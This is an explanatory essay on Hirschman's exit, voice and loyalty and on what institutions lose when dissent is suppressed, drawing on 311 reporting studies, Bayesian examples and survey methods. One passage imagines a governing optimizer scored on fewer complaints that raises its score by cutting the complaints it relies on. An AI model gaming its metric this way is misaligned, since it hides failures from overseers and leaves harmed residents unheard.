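# Exit, voice and the loss of information when dissent is suppressed

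## Hirschman's account of exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a short book published in 1970, the German-born American economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) set out a theory of how people respond when an organization they depend on gets worse, and what its managers learn from the response. Exit means leaving, as when customers buy elsewhere, members resign or citizens emigrate. Voice means any attempt to change the organization by telling its managers, their superiors or the public what is wrong, from a letter of complaint to a street protest. Loyalty is an attachment that keeps dissatisfied people from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work. Researchers have since applied the three terms to schools, health services, marriages and states.

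The theory bears on government because rulers can make both exit and voice harder. They can stop exit by closing the border, and reduce voice by punishing critics, deleting what they write or using procedure to stall their complaints. This makes the country quieter, but officials may also lose the reports from which they would have learned that a policy was hurting people. It is still disputed how large that loss is and whether other kinds of information can make up for it. The same questions arise when AI systems take over parts of public administration.

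### Repairable lapses and slack

Hirschman started from the pessimistic premise that firms, public agencies and associations of every kind sometimes perform badly, often for no deep reason. A railway lets its trains run late, for example, or a school keeps a poor head teacher for too long. Managers could repair many such lapses if they knew about them and had a reason to act. Hirschman called this recovery "recuperation", and his book is about the forces that cause it.

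Economists of the time largely ignored the problem. In the textbook model of perfect competition, a firm that declines loses its customers to rivals and closes, and better firms take over its workers and capital, so it hardly matters whether the original firm could have recovered. Hirschman objected that real competition is often weak and that a firm's closure wastes a lot. The objection is stronger for a police force or a tax office, which has no rival ready to replace it.

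Hirschman's second premise concerns slack, the gap between what an organization achieves and what it could achieve with the resources it has. He took the term from the organization theorists Richard Cyert and James March, who saw slack as a useful reserve for bad times. Hirschman agreed but warned that a society producing well above subsistence can decline a great deal before anyone has to notice. He compared human beings with baboons, for whom a fall in the group's performance would mean disaster, while a human society with a surplus feels only discomfort, at least at first. A rich country can thus run a bad hospital system for decades. Slack delays the point at which managers have to notice a decline, and until then they depend on hearing about it from the people it hurts.

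### How managers find out

Exit works through lost revenue or falling numbers. When quality falls, some customers leave, revenue drops, and managers look for the cause. Hirschman argued that a firm needs a mixture of alert customers, who leave quickly, and inert ones, who stay. The alert customers' departure gives managers a reason to look for the fault, and the inert customers' spending keeps the firm from going under before they can fix it.

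People who use voice complain to managers directly, or to others with power over those managers, such as an owner, a minister or a newspaper's readers. They can also explain what has gone wrong, which managers seldom learn from a departure. Hirschman thought that voice, like exit, could be excessive, since protest can become so harassing that it hinders recovery.

Exit and voice have an effect only if managers care about them. Hirschman started from a case in which managers had little reason to mind losing customers. In the 1960s, Nigeria's state railway was losing traffic to lorries, even on hauls of some 800 miles from the groundnut-growing north to the ports, a distance at which rail should have had the advantage. The public treasury covered the railway's deficits, so losing revenue hardly troubled its managers, contrary to what an economist focused on competition would expect. The shippers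 who might have complained most loudly had already switched to lorries, so exit had also removed the voice to which managers might have responded.

Hirschman (1978) returned to this point in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, drawing on anthropology. Claude Lévi-Strauss had described how families among the Nambikuara of central Brazil left a chief who was too demanding or bad at finding food and joined a better-managed band. The anthropological studies contained little evidence on whether the abandoned chief then improved. Hirschman guessed that a band would try to improve after losing members to a better-run neighbour, but that after a quarrel those who stayed were probably satisfied to be rid of the other side. He also noticed that the habit of leaving reinforces itself, because people who can settle a dispute by walking away have little occasion to develop ways of arguing it out.

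Economists admired competition, which is a form of exit, and overlooked what complaint could add. Milton Friedman, in arguing for school vouchers, described withdrawing a child from a school as the direct way for parents to express a view, and the political process as cumbersome. Political scientists studied participation and protest, and tended to consider exit only as desertion or treason. Eight years after the book, Hirschman conceded that he had put more effort into correcting the economists. He had discussed the state only briefly, and then mostly officials who resign over policies they oppose.

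He also changed his mind about how much exit and voice demand of people. In the book he had assumed that exit required no sacrifice unless loyalty held people back, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. Hirschman (1974), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article that reused the book's title, called this advocacy of voice "too timid". A manufacturer that has spent months teaching a supplier to make a special part would have to pay to teach another if it switched, so it has good reason to complain first. Leaving is usually harder for citizens, and the difficulty varies greatly among them. Hirschman observed that in American cities the ability to "vote with one's feet" depends on wealth and race.

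Voice is also more of a burden in some situations than in others, and people sometimes find it rewarding. A better public policy benefits even people who did nothing to obtain it, so each person is tempted to leave the complaining to others. People who seem apathetic may care strongly but hope that somebody else will act. Yet the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 convinced Hirschman that people sometimes seek out political action as a reward in itself. He expected this mostly where a public interest was at stake. Consumers will switch brands if a food loses its flavour, but some will speak up if it becomes a health hazard. How much people complain therefore depends on the kind of failure and the political mood as well as on how much has gone wrong.

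### Loyalty

Another drawback of exit, illustrated by the Nigerian shippers, is that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are also the people who would have complained most usefully. Parents who move their children out of a declining state school are often the ones who would have fought to improve it. In Hirschman's account, loyalty counteracts this. A member who is attached to an organization, and who thinks that he or someone else can still turn it around, stays and argues. Loyalty does most to help the organization recover when it delays exit without ruling it out, because managers listen more closely to a critic who might leave.

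Too much loyalty discourages members from speaking up. Hirschman pointed out that organizations can manufacture loyalty by charging high entry fees and imposing stiff penalties for leaving, and that these members might neither leave nor speak up.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, define loyalty without attachment. Their model gives people three possible responses to a change for the worse, and anyone who neither leaves nor speaks counts as loyal. Such people stay because they are powerless to do anything else, not because they have a constructive purpose. Later writers had added "neglect" to Hirschman's list, meaning that people let the relationship slide, but this model treats neglect as a form of exit. The disagreement is partly over a word, but it matters in practice because officials who see a population stay and keep quiet cannot tell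 from that alone whether people do so out of affection or helplessness. This report uses loyalty in Hirschman's sense and describes people who cannot leave as lacking exit.

### Four kinds of organization

Near the end of the book, Hirschman sorted organizations by whether their members react strongly to decline through exit, voice, both or neither.

| | Members use exit | Members make little use of exit |
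|---|---|---|
| **Members use voice** | Voluntary associations, competing political parties, firms that sell to a few large buyers | Family, tribe, nation, church, the single party in a one-party state that is not totalitarian |
| **Members make little use of voice** | Competitive firms in relation to their customers | The party in a totalitarian one-party state, terrorist groups, criminal gangs |

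Hirschman described types of organization and did not count cases. He listed the nation among the organizations whose members have voice but little exit. He later qualified this by noting that the absolutist states of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe had only just won their long fight against breakaway territories when merchants acquired forms of wealth they could move abroad, such as bills of exchange and company stock.

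The bottom right-hand cell matters most for the suppression of dissent. It contains organizations that treat exit as treason and voice as mutiny. Hirschman argued that they are likely to be less viable in the long run than the others, because heavy punishment keeps members from leaving or protesting until things have become very bad. By then, recovery is impossible or nobody wants it any more. Members who have held back for so long also act with such force that they destroy the organization instead of reforming it. Hirschman himself later returned to the case of East Germany in 1989.

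Hirschman's argument assumes, without saying so, that leaders have no other adequate way of learning about decline. A party with good informers, honest inspectors or reliable statistics might correct itself without hearing any complaints. The argument also requires that the lapses grow if nobody attends to them. Some organizations in this cell have lasted very well. The Sicilian Mafia, which punishes both defectors and those who talk, dates from the nineteenth century. The claim is best taken as a tendency whose strength depends on what other information leaders have.

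Hirschman also assumed that governments and firms would heed people agitating for change if they could hear them. His biographer, Jeremy Adelman, made this point in *Listen Closely*, published in Public Books for the book's fiftieth anniversary, and noted that Hirschman was writing in a decade of civil-rights, feminist and consumer movements. A government may instead let critics speak to relieve pressure, without changing anything.

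Other critics questioned the theory's structure. Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, criticised the book's internal logic in detail. One difficulty is that a dissatisfied person makes two decisions, whether to stay or leave and whether to speak or keep silent, and so can complain while leaving or stay and say nothing. The table allows for these combinations, but much of the book treats exit and voice as alternatives. Dowding, John and colleagues, in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, a 2000 literature review, found the results of three decades of work "somewhat disappointing" compared with the original insight, and attributed this to a scheme that is more complex than it looks.

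Exit and voice can each take several forms in local government. In *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, Dowding and John divide each into three types for a survey on local services. A resident can exit by moving house, switching from a public provider to a private one, or switching between public providers. Voice can be a private complaint, a vote or collective action. A town hall that counts only the complaints it receives is therefore measuring just one of the six responses.

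### Failure, discontent and complaint in an automated administration

Suppose that such a town hall hands part of its work to a governing optimizer, meaning an AI system, or an administration that relies on one, that chooses public measures to improve a numerical score. The system decides where to send repair crews, and in what order, to fix potholes, blocked drains and broken streetlights. It also runs the website where residents report faults. The council gives it a better score when there are fewer complaints per month. To do its job, the system needs a model of citizens' interests, meaning an estimate of what people need and want, and it builds much of that estimate from complaints. It therefore improves its score by reducing the complaints it uses as evidence.

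Whether this does harm depends on the gaps between failure, discontent and complaint, which people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech. A failure is a case in which an institution harms or neglects the interests it exists to serve, such as a broken streetlight, whether or not anyone reports it. Discontent is what a resident feels when she minds walking home in the dark. A complaint is the report she may then send. Failures can occur without discontent, as when a water supply carries a poison that nobody can taste, or when people have never known a street with working lights and expect none. Discontent can also arise where the institution has done nothing wrong. For example, a driver may resent a bus lane that serves the district well. Much discontent never becomes a complaint, because complaining takes time, seems useless or carries a risk.

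Suppose 1,000 streetlights are broken, 600 of them annoy somebody, and a quarter of those 600 are reported. The council receives 150 complaints, so the reporting rate, the share of failures that lead to a complaint, is 15 per cent. A year later it receives 75. If residents are as ready to report as before, the number of broken lights has fallen to 500. But if the website now requires an account, a photograph and a reference number from the lamp post, all 1,000 lights may still be out while the reporting rate has dropped to 7.5 per cent. The council's score improves by the same amount in both cases. The second would be suppression of voice, which covers anything that lowers the reporting rate without removing failures, whether or not anyone intended it.

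## What a complaint tells an institution that a departure does not

A council that cannot tell from complaints whether its streetlights are working would learn little from whether residents are moving away. People move for jobs, rents and family, and few sell a house because their street is dark. Even if some did, the council would see only a slightly smaller population, with nothing to connect the drop to the lights.

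Managers need to find out whether something is wrong, what it is, whom it affects and how they might fix it. Complaints can help with all four questions, while departures help mainly with the first, and sometimes not even with that.

### What managers can learn from each signal

Falling revenue or enrolment is often good evidence that something is wrong. People usually give something up when they leave, so they seldom do it for effect, whereas a complaint can take little effort and a campaign can produce thousands. But revenue and enrolment may hold steady even when people leave. Hirschman described suppliers who are all equally unsatisfactory and whose disappointed customers switch back and forth between them, so that each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. Suppose a town has three nurseries with 100 children each, and every year ten families leave each nursery in disgust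 and enrol at one of the others. Thirty families have acted on their discontent, yet every nursery still has 100 children and the same income. An owner who counted departures separately from arrivals would notice the turnover, but she would have no financial reason to look into it.

A departure gives an institution little idea of what is wrong. Parents who take a child out of a nursery may have left because of the food, the fees, the staff or a new job in another town. A mother who complains can explain that the children stay indoors whenever one of the carers is ill. Hirschman used the example of nurseries to contrast the detail in complaints with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He thought this detail mattered most for services like these, where the provider is still learning how to do the job and the parents may not know either.

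Managers can often see who has left, but they learn nothing that way about people who are just as unhappy and cannot leave. In 1966 the political scientists Orbell and Uno asked residents of Columbus, Ohio, which neighbourhood problems worried them and what they planned to do. Hirschman reported that the answers fell into two groups, moving away and political action. Black residents were more likely to choose political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas, because segregated housing gave them fewer places to go. Lower-status whites were especially inclined to move. The survey recorded plans, not actions, but if city officials had judged neighbourhoods by who was moving out, they would probably have learned mostly about white residents.

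A person who complains may also propose a remedy. Her proposal may be mistaken, or good for her but bad for others, but managers can ask her about it and discuss possible solutions with her. They cannot do this with someone who has left without a word. People can explain why they are leaving, but whether they do may depend on what they risk by being candid. An official who hopes for another post, for example, may well say nothing. Hirschman mentioned a study, then under way, by Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband of resignations from the cabinet and other top posts in the United States and Britain since 1900. They wanted to know whether officials who gave their reasons in public had been more or less likely to return to office than those who left quietly.

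### When the people who complain leave first

Exit can also reduce the number of complaints, as it did when the Nigerian railway's most demanding shippers switched to lorries. The same can happen at a state school, and its records can then become misleading.

Suppose that 100 families use a school whose teaching gets worse. Twenty would complain and the other 80 would put up with it. Fifteen of the 20 can afford a private school, and leave. Enrolment falls by 15 per cent, while complaints fall by 75 per cent, from 20 to five. If 15 families chosen at random had left instead, about three would have been complainers, and the school would still have received about 17 complaints.

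Adjusting for the number of remaining families does not help much, because complaints per family also drop, from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. The head teacher can truthfully report this fall of more than two-thirds, although the teaching is no better. The loss of pupils is a more accurate warning, but she could easily attribute it to a falling birth rate.

The example depends on the assumption that the families who would complain are also the ones most likely to leave. The Columbus survey gives this some support, since many residents were considering both moving and political action. Hirschman drew the hopeful conclusion that if the decision to leave is often close, a small improvement in how a city handles complaints could persuade many people to stay and argue.

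Another way to keep critics inside an institution is to make leaving more expensive. In Britain, defenders of the National Health Service opposed giving private patients the cheaper medicines and laboratory tests that the service provided. Hirschman explained that they knew the service had failings and wanted educated, vocal middle-class people to stay in it as critics. Their complaints help other patients only if those patients have the same problems. A lawyer's complaint about waiting times may shorten the queue for everyone, but her complaint about the lack of evening parking does nothing for patients who come by bus.

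### The threat to leave

Others think that governments and public services ignore people who cannot leave. Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats voice as the capacity to help set policy, which requires resources. Members with voice receive a share of what the organization and its members gain when nobody leaves, so the value of voice depends on whether members could leave.

The ability to leave matters even more in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. The government takes something from a citizen, for example through a new tax. It backs down only if it needs him more than it needs the tax, and if he would lose less by leaving than by paying. Suppose he would lose 10 by paying and 6 by leaving, and his presence is worth 25 to the government. His threat to leave is believable, so the government backs down. If he would lose 14 by leaving, his protest changes nothing,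 because the government knows he will stay and pay.

An example of the model is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. The family did not have to complain about taxes on invested capital, because Swedish governments, even Social Democratic ones, kept them low knowing that it could move its money abroad.

Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, wants to extend the power that comes from being able to leave to people who are not rich. He argues that the right and the means to leave can be an effective source of power that takes little effort to use, particularly for those without voice. Making oneself heard in a large democracy takes education, organization and time, and people with little of these mostly stay silent. School vouchers are his model, because they would give every parent a choice that rich parents already have.

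*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to both works, accepts that people who can leave easily have power. Its main objection to the formal model is that the government in it already knows how much each measure hurts and who would leave because of it, so a complaint cannot add any information. Real governments know much less. The reply gives the example of a dictator who wonders whether he can raise water charges fivefold. His subjects need water and cannot buy it elsewhere, so they cannot threaten to leave. He can still learn from their protest long before it could bring him down, by doubling the price, then tripling it, and stopping at the first signs that people are organizing.

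A 2020 study of agricultural societies by Ahmed and Stasavage found that rulers were more likely to set up local and national councils where it was hard to judge how much tax peasants could pay, for instance because the soil varied from place to place. This fits the idea that rulers who lack information have reason to make it easier for people to speak up, although the councils may have served other purposes.

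American party politics provides another counter-example. Members at a party's extreme had enough influence to get Barry Goldwater nominated for president in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972. The standard model of party competition implies that a party can ignore these members, who have nowhere else to go, and court voters in the middle. Hirschman concluded that people who cannot leave use voice with special energy. Two nominations are too few to establish a rule, and a defender of the model could answer that these members were free to stay at home on election day, which is a kind of exit.

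*Taking Voice Seriously* conjectures that governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. When it is very easy, people leave or credibly threaten to. When it is impossible, they organize. In between, leaving is too hard to be a strong threat but still possible enough to weaken the pressure to organize, so people are likely to do neither. The reply calls for experiments to test this conjecture, which assumes that complaining carries a modest, fixed burden. If a ruler punishes critics, that assumption fails, and people with no way out may keep quiet too.

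The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the possibility of leaving can strengthen voice even though actual departures weaken it. A threat to leave gives managers a reason to listen, but they still have to find out what to change. In the Wallenbergs' case, everybody knew which tax they would mind. A school that fears losing a pupil with a voucher has to learn from her parents what is wrong, and after they have moved her it is probably too late to ask. Vouchers may not produce much of a threat, either, because most families have only a few schools or hospitals within reach, and a provider that can replace each user it loses with one from another provider has as little to fear as the three nurseries did.

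### Who complains when complaining is free

Complaints can mislead even if nobody leaves and complaining takes almost no effort. Many North American cities run hotlines on which residents can report potholes, damaged trees and similar problems. New York's, known as 311, receives more than three million reports a year. When residents of a district make few reports, the city cannot tell whether they have few problems or are not reporting them.

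Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used repeated reports of the same incident to distinguish districts with few problems from districts where people seldom report them, without sending anyone out to count the problems. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is down, and later reports show how readily people who come across it report it. The researchers divide the number of later reports in a district by the total time in which people could have made them. For each tree, that time runs from the first report until an inspector or a work crew attends to it, up to a limit of 100 days in the main analysis. They leave out first reports because trees that nobody reported never enter the records, so including them would make residents of every district seem more likely to report problems than they are.

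The reporting rate, usually written λ, is the number of reports per day for each incident. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average wait before the first report is 1/λ days, which can be calculated even if nobody recorded when the incident began. Suppose two districts each have ten fallen trees, and each tree lies there for 20 days after the first report, giving 200 days of observation per district. Residents of the first district send 40 further reports, or 0.2 a day per tree, so the average wait for a first report is five days. Residents of the second send ten, or 0.05 a day per tree, so the average wait is 20 days.

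As in the streetlight example, the same frequency, λ, determines the reporting rate. If each fallen tree lies in the street for 20 days before a neighbour drags it away, the share of trees that someone reports is 1 − e^(−20λ), which is 98 per cent in the first district and 63 per cent in the second.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that the public sent to New York's parks department between mid-2017 and mid-2020. They discarded repeat reports from the same caller where they could identify them, and compared trees of similar condition, size and risk. Some neighbourhoods still reported problems three times as fast as others. The differences between Manhattan and Queens were large for every kind of problem. These are their estimates of the average time before anyone reports one:

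| Problem with an average-sized tree | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents reported problems faster in neighbourhoods with higher population density, more graduates, higher incomes and a larger share of white residents, and more slowly where more residents were black. Each association is modest. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in the white share went with a reporting frequency about 6 per cent higher. These characteristics tend to occur together, so Liu and colleagues do not claim that any one of them is the cause. More people pass each tree in dense neighbourhoods, but this is only part of the explanation, because the other associations hardly changed when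 the researchers allowed for density. When they repeated the analysis with more than 900,000 requests about streets and water in Chicago, some of the social differences were not the same. A city therefore has to measure its own reporting bias and cannot assume that it matches New York's.

Tropical Storm Isaias provided a good check on the method because the researchers knew roughly when the damage had occurred, which they usually do not. The storm struck New York around noon on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of its usual 200 or so. When the researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing kinds of incident and neighbourhoods than at dating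 a single incident. The main model also treats about two-thirds of incidents as ones that could never have drawn a second report, though a version without that feature gave similar results.

An institution should therefore not rank needs by the number of complaints. Queens residents were slower to report any given problem than Manhattan residents, even though Queens sent 90,930 of the tree requests and Manhattan only 14,702. Counting incidents per tree would not have revealed this either, since neighbourhoods with more recorded incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting frequencies.

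The parks department gives priority for inspection to hazards, to incidents reported earlier and to those with more reports. Incidents in a district that is slow to report therefore get lower priority, because they join the queue late and each gathers fewer reports. For problems in the highest risk group, the median time from occurrence to repair was within two days in Manhattan and within 14 in Queens. Reporting accounted for a substantial part of such delays, and inspection and repair for the rest. Bronx residents reported the most dangerous problems quickly but still waited a long time for repairs.

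Liu and colleagues propose that the department order incidents by when they probably occurred. If two hazards are reported on the same morning, one in Manhattan and one in Queens, the one in Queens has probably been there about two days longer and should be handled first. The department could also put more crews into districts that report slowly, or send inspectors there without waiting for a call. It was considering all of these measures when the paper came out. Election results would be a poor substitute for these measures, because the neighbourhoods whose social make-up was associated with slow reporting also tended to have lower turnout.

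All these corrections depend on repeated reports, so they work only for problems that several strangers can come across independently. Liu and colleagues say their method does not easily handle bed bugs in a flat or food poisoning, because the few people who might report them are likely to talk to one another. Much of what governments do to people is even more private. When an office wrongly refuses someone a benefit, she is often the only person who can complain, and if she does not, there is no other report from which to estimate how many others have kept quiet.

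## What silence means when complaining is costly

A benefits office that hears nothing from a claimant can still estimate the chance that it decided her case wrongly. Officials need to know how often the office makes mistakes, how often people complain about mistakes, and how often they complain about correct decisions. They can then calculate the chance using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

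Suppose the office decides 1,000 claims and gets 200 of them wrong. Of the people it has wronged, 60 per cent complain, which makes 120 complaints. Five per cent of the 800 people who received a correct decision complain as well, perhaps because they misunderstood the rules, and that adds 40. Since 120 of the 160 complaints are justified, a complaint raises the probability of a mistake from 20 per cent to 75 per cent. The other 840 claimants stay silent, and the office has wronged 80 of them:

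P(mistake | silence) = P(silence | mistake) × P(mistake) ÷ P(silence) = 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 9.5 per cent

Silence is fairly good news in this office, because it halves the chance that something went wrong.

Now suppose the office starts to re-examine every other payment a person receives as soon as she complains. People learn of this, and complaints fall from 16 per cent of cases to 1.6 per cent, with the same proportional drop among the wronged and the rest. The office still makes 200 mistakes, but it receives only 12 justified complaints and four unfounded ones. Because 75 per cent of complaints are still justified, the staff who handle them notice nothing unusual. But the office has now wronged 188 of the 984 people who stay silent, or about 19 per cent, which is almost the same as the 20 per cent an official would have guessed without looking at the complaints.

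Information theory offers a measure of this loss. An official's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is one bit when both answers are equally likely and zero when she knows the answer. If the probability of a yes is p, her uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, or 0.72 bits when p is 20 per cent. In the office where people complain freely, her uncertainty rises to 0.81 bits if a claimant has complained and falls to 0.45 bits if he has not. The average over all claimants is 0.51 bits, so the complaints system gives her about 0.21 bits of information per case. When complaints are ten times rarer, it gives her about 0.017 bits, roughly a thirteenth as much.

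A large office could still work out its total number of mistakes from the few complaints it received if its officials knew exactly what share of mistakes led to complaints. With a million claims, they would have 16,000 complaints to calculate from. They would know that many claimants who needed help had stayed silent, but not which ones. Officials seldom know this share, however, and complaint records don't show the things that lower it, such as fear or a longer form.

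### Fewer mistakes or fewer reports

The share of cases that lead to a complaint, c, depends on the share of cases that go wrong, p, the reporting rate, q, and the share of correctly handled cases that draw a complaint anyway, r:

c = pq + (1 − p)r

Officials who count complaints observe c and have to guess the other three quantities. If complaints fall from 160 to 80, the benefits office may now be making about 55 mistakes instead of 200, or it may still be making 200 while everyone has become half as likely to complain.

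Officials could investigate the complaints to try to decide between these explanations. If the office had really improved, only 33 of the 80 complaints would be justified, because mistakes would be rarer while unfounded complaints continued. If everyone had become half as likely to complain, 60 would be justified. The test works only if deterrence affects justified and unfounded complaints equally. Suppose the office still makes 200 mistakes, but fear has silenced mostly the people harmed by them. If 33 of those people complain, along with 47 of the 800 others, the office again receives 80 complaints, 33 of them justified, just as it would if it had cut its mistakes by almost three quarters.

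Telling the two offices apart requires checking cases in which nobody complained. If inspectors reopened 200 of these cases at random from each office, they would find about five mistakes in the improved office and about 36 in the one where people are afraid to complain. This method works when mistakes leave traces in a file. A supervisor's threats leave none, so an inspector would have to ask the workers, who may be as afraid to answer as they are to file a complaint.

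In an online experiment on China, people's willingness to complain about a law changed substantially while the law stayed the same. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* reports that nationalist videos supporting the law cut people's willingness to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, or 42 per cent, while videos critical of the law raised it by 6.6 points, or 58 per cent. These figures imply that about 11 per cent of those who saw neither kind of video were willing to object, compared with roughly 7 per cent after the nationalist videos and 18 per cent after the critical ones. An official who judged the law by counting objections might have concluded that it was much better after the nationalist videos than after the critical ones.

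The videos apparently worked in large part by changing what viewers believed about other people's opinions. In a follow-up experiment, when the researchers told participants how many other people thought badly of the law's critics, the videos no longer had any effect on willingness to object. The videos may also have changed some viewers' minds about the law, in which case the objections did track a change in discontent, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

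### When effort makes complaints more reliable

An official might reply that some discouragement is useful, because when complaining takes no effort, serious complaints get lost among trivial ones. Mostly people with a real grievance would fill in a form that takes half an hour. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann formalised a related idea in 1993 in a signalling model of political action, in which each citizen knows something about how well a policy is working and must make some sacrifice to protest. People would not make that sacrifice for nothing, so a leader can learn from the size of a protest as long as she discounts the extremists who would have turned out anyway.

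Requiring people to fill in a half-hour form to complain can sometimes leave officials better informed. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions, 200 of them mistaken, and the form reduces the share of correct decisions that draw complaints from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the share of mistaken ones from 60 per cent to 50 per cent. The office then receives 104 complaints instead of 160, and 96 per cent of them are justified. It also learns slightly more per case, about 0.25 bits instead of 0.21. The form mildly suppresses voice, since it lowers the reporting rate, but officials are better informed because it discourages unfounded complaints by a much larger proportion than justified ones.

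The effort of complaining does not always separate strong complaints from weak ones. A retired lawyer with a weak case can spare half an hour for a form more easily than a mother with two jobs and a strong case, who may also find the form harder to understand. The office would then hear from whoever has the time and education to complain. In New York, residents of some neighbourhoods took much longer than others to report similarly dangerous trees, even though a report required only a call or a few clicks.

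Fear of punishment is worse than effort in this respect, because it often grows with the seriousness of the complaint. An official who takes bribes has more reason to punish someone who saw him take the money than someone who complains about the opening hours. If 200 of 1,000 decisions are mistakes, and intimidation reduces justified complaints from 60 per cent of mistakes to 6 per cent but unfounded ones only from 5 per cent of correct decisions to 4 per cent, then only 12 of the 44 remaining complaints are justified. A decision that draws a complaint then has a 27 per cent chance of being a mistake, compared with 20 per cent for decisions overall. Officials who see so many unfounded complaints may decide to discourage complaints further. Penalizing only complaints that a fair inquiry had found to be dishonest would have the opposite effect, but people would have to trust the inquiry.

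People who report serious wrongdoing seem to suffer for it. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) cites research by Adams-Prassl and colleagues, who found that people who reported violence by a co-worker had large losses of employment and earnings for at least five years. Some of that loss may come from the violence rather than from reporting it. A worker deciding whether to speak cannot easily separate the two effects either, since she sees that colleagues who reported an attack did badly afterwards.

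### When complaining is almost free

Artificial intelligence may create the opposite problem by making complaints almost effortless to write. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that public administration has always relied on the effort of writing a comment, filing an appeal or requesting a record to keep submissions to a number that human staff could read. With a language model, one person can produce thousands of plausible submissions, each worded differently, and many agencies must by law process whatever they receive. Each person or group then has a reason to send more to get noticed, which makes it harder for anyone to be noticed.

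The paper gives the example of local election offices after the American election of 2020. Activists sent them so many requests for public records that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to searching for documents. The activists did this without advanced AI, so the case shows that offices are vulnerable to large numbers of submissions but not how much AI would add to the problem.

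Checking that each submission comes from a real person would stop someone from posing as thousands of citizens, but it would not restore what officials used to learn from the effort people put into writing. In a later draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that officials often take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. If everyone has an AI assistant to write such letters, a letter's length and quality no longer indicate this, even when every letter is sincere.

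Suppose the benefits office makes mistakes in 20 per cent of its decisions, and claimants' assistants automatically complain about 90 per cent of the mistakes and 80 per cent of the correct decisions. For every 1,000 decisions, the office receives 820 complaints, of which 22 per cent are justified. A complaint therefore raises the probability that a decision was mistaken only from 20 to 22 per cent. The table compares this with the other cases, using the same rate of mistakes in every row.

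| | Mistakes that lead to a complaint | Correct decisions that lead to a complaint | Chance of a mistake if someone complains | Chance of a mistake if nobody does | Information per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People complain freely | 60% | 5% | 75% | 9.5% | 0.21 bits |
| All complaints ten times rarer | 6% | 0.5% | 75% | 19% | 0.017 bits |
| Effort deters mostly unfounded complaints | 50% | 0.5% | 96% | 11% | 0.25 bits |
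| Fear deters mostly justified complaints | 6% | 4% | 27% | 20% | 0.001 bits |
| AI assistants complain about almost everything | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% | 0.009 bits |

The flood does less harm where officials can check the claims in a complaint. If an AI assistant reports that the office used last year's income to calculate a payment, a clerk can look up the figure, and it does not matter how easy the report was to write. The table records only whether somebody complained, so it leaves out such detail. Public comments on a proposed regulation are more vulnerable, because officials often want to know how many people object and how strongly, which they cannot look up.

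Making complaints easier to write also helps people whom the half-hour form would have discouraged, including those who write poorly or do not speak the official language well. Agencies can also use AI to sort the complaints they receive, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a biased sorting system would amplify some voices and dampen others. The system would determine whose complaints a person reads, and people might stop complaining if it never passed theirs on.

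Governments can flood a channel on purpose. The review *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) describes the political scientist Margaret Roberts's distinction between censorship by fear, friction and flooding. Fear relies on punishment, friction makes information slower or harder to reach, and flooding buries it under other material. Talgatova adds that citizens who lose trust in what they read may disengage altogether. A government can thus lower the reporting rate without deleting messages or arresting anyone.

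### Preference falsification

People who fear the consequences of criticism may also praise what they privately dislike. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, and used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People who falsify their preferences respond to what they think others believe and will punish, as viewers of the Chinese videos seem to have done. Each person who hides their discontent makes other discontented people more likely to think they are alone.

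False praise can mislead officials more than silence does. If wronged and well-treated claimants are equally likely to tell the benefits office that they are satisfied, their answers contain no information about how they were treated, and an official who knows this can ignore them. She is misled if she takes the answers at face value or misjudges how many are false. To avoid this, she needs an estimate of how many people are hiding their views, which she cannot get by asking them outright.

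### Measuring hidden opposition in Russia

Political scientists have tried to obtain such estimates with list experiments, in which people can express an opinion without anyone learning that they hold it. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used the method in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017). Interviewers showed one randomly chosen group the names of three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and asked how many of the three they supported, but not which. Another group saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's.

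People who saw three names supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who also saw Putin's name supported 1.92. Because chance decided who saw which list, Putin's name must account for the difference of 0.81, which implies that 81 per cent supported him. When interviewers asked about Putin directly, 86 per cent said they supported him. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, and Frye and colleagues concluded that most of his support was sincere.

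The list does not protect people who support none of the four politicians, because saying so reveals that they do not support Putin. Many respondents could be in this position, since most Russian politicians are unpopular. Frye and colleagues checked for this problem and found little sign that it had distorted their results much.

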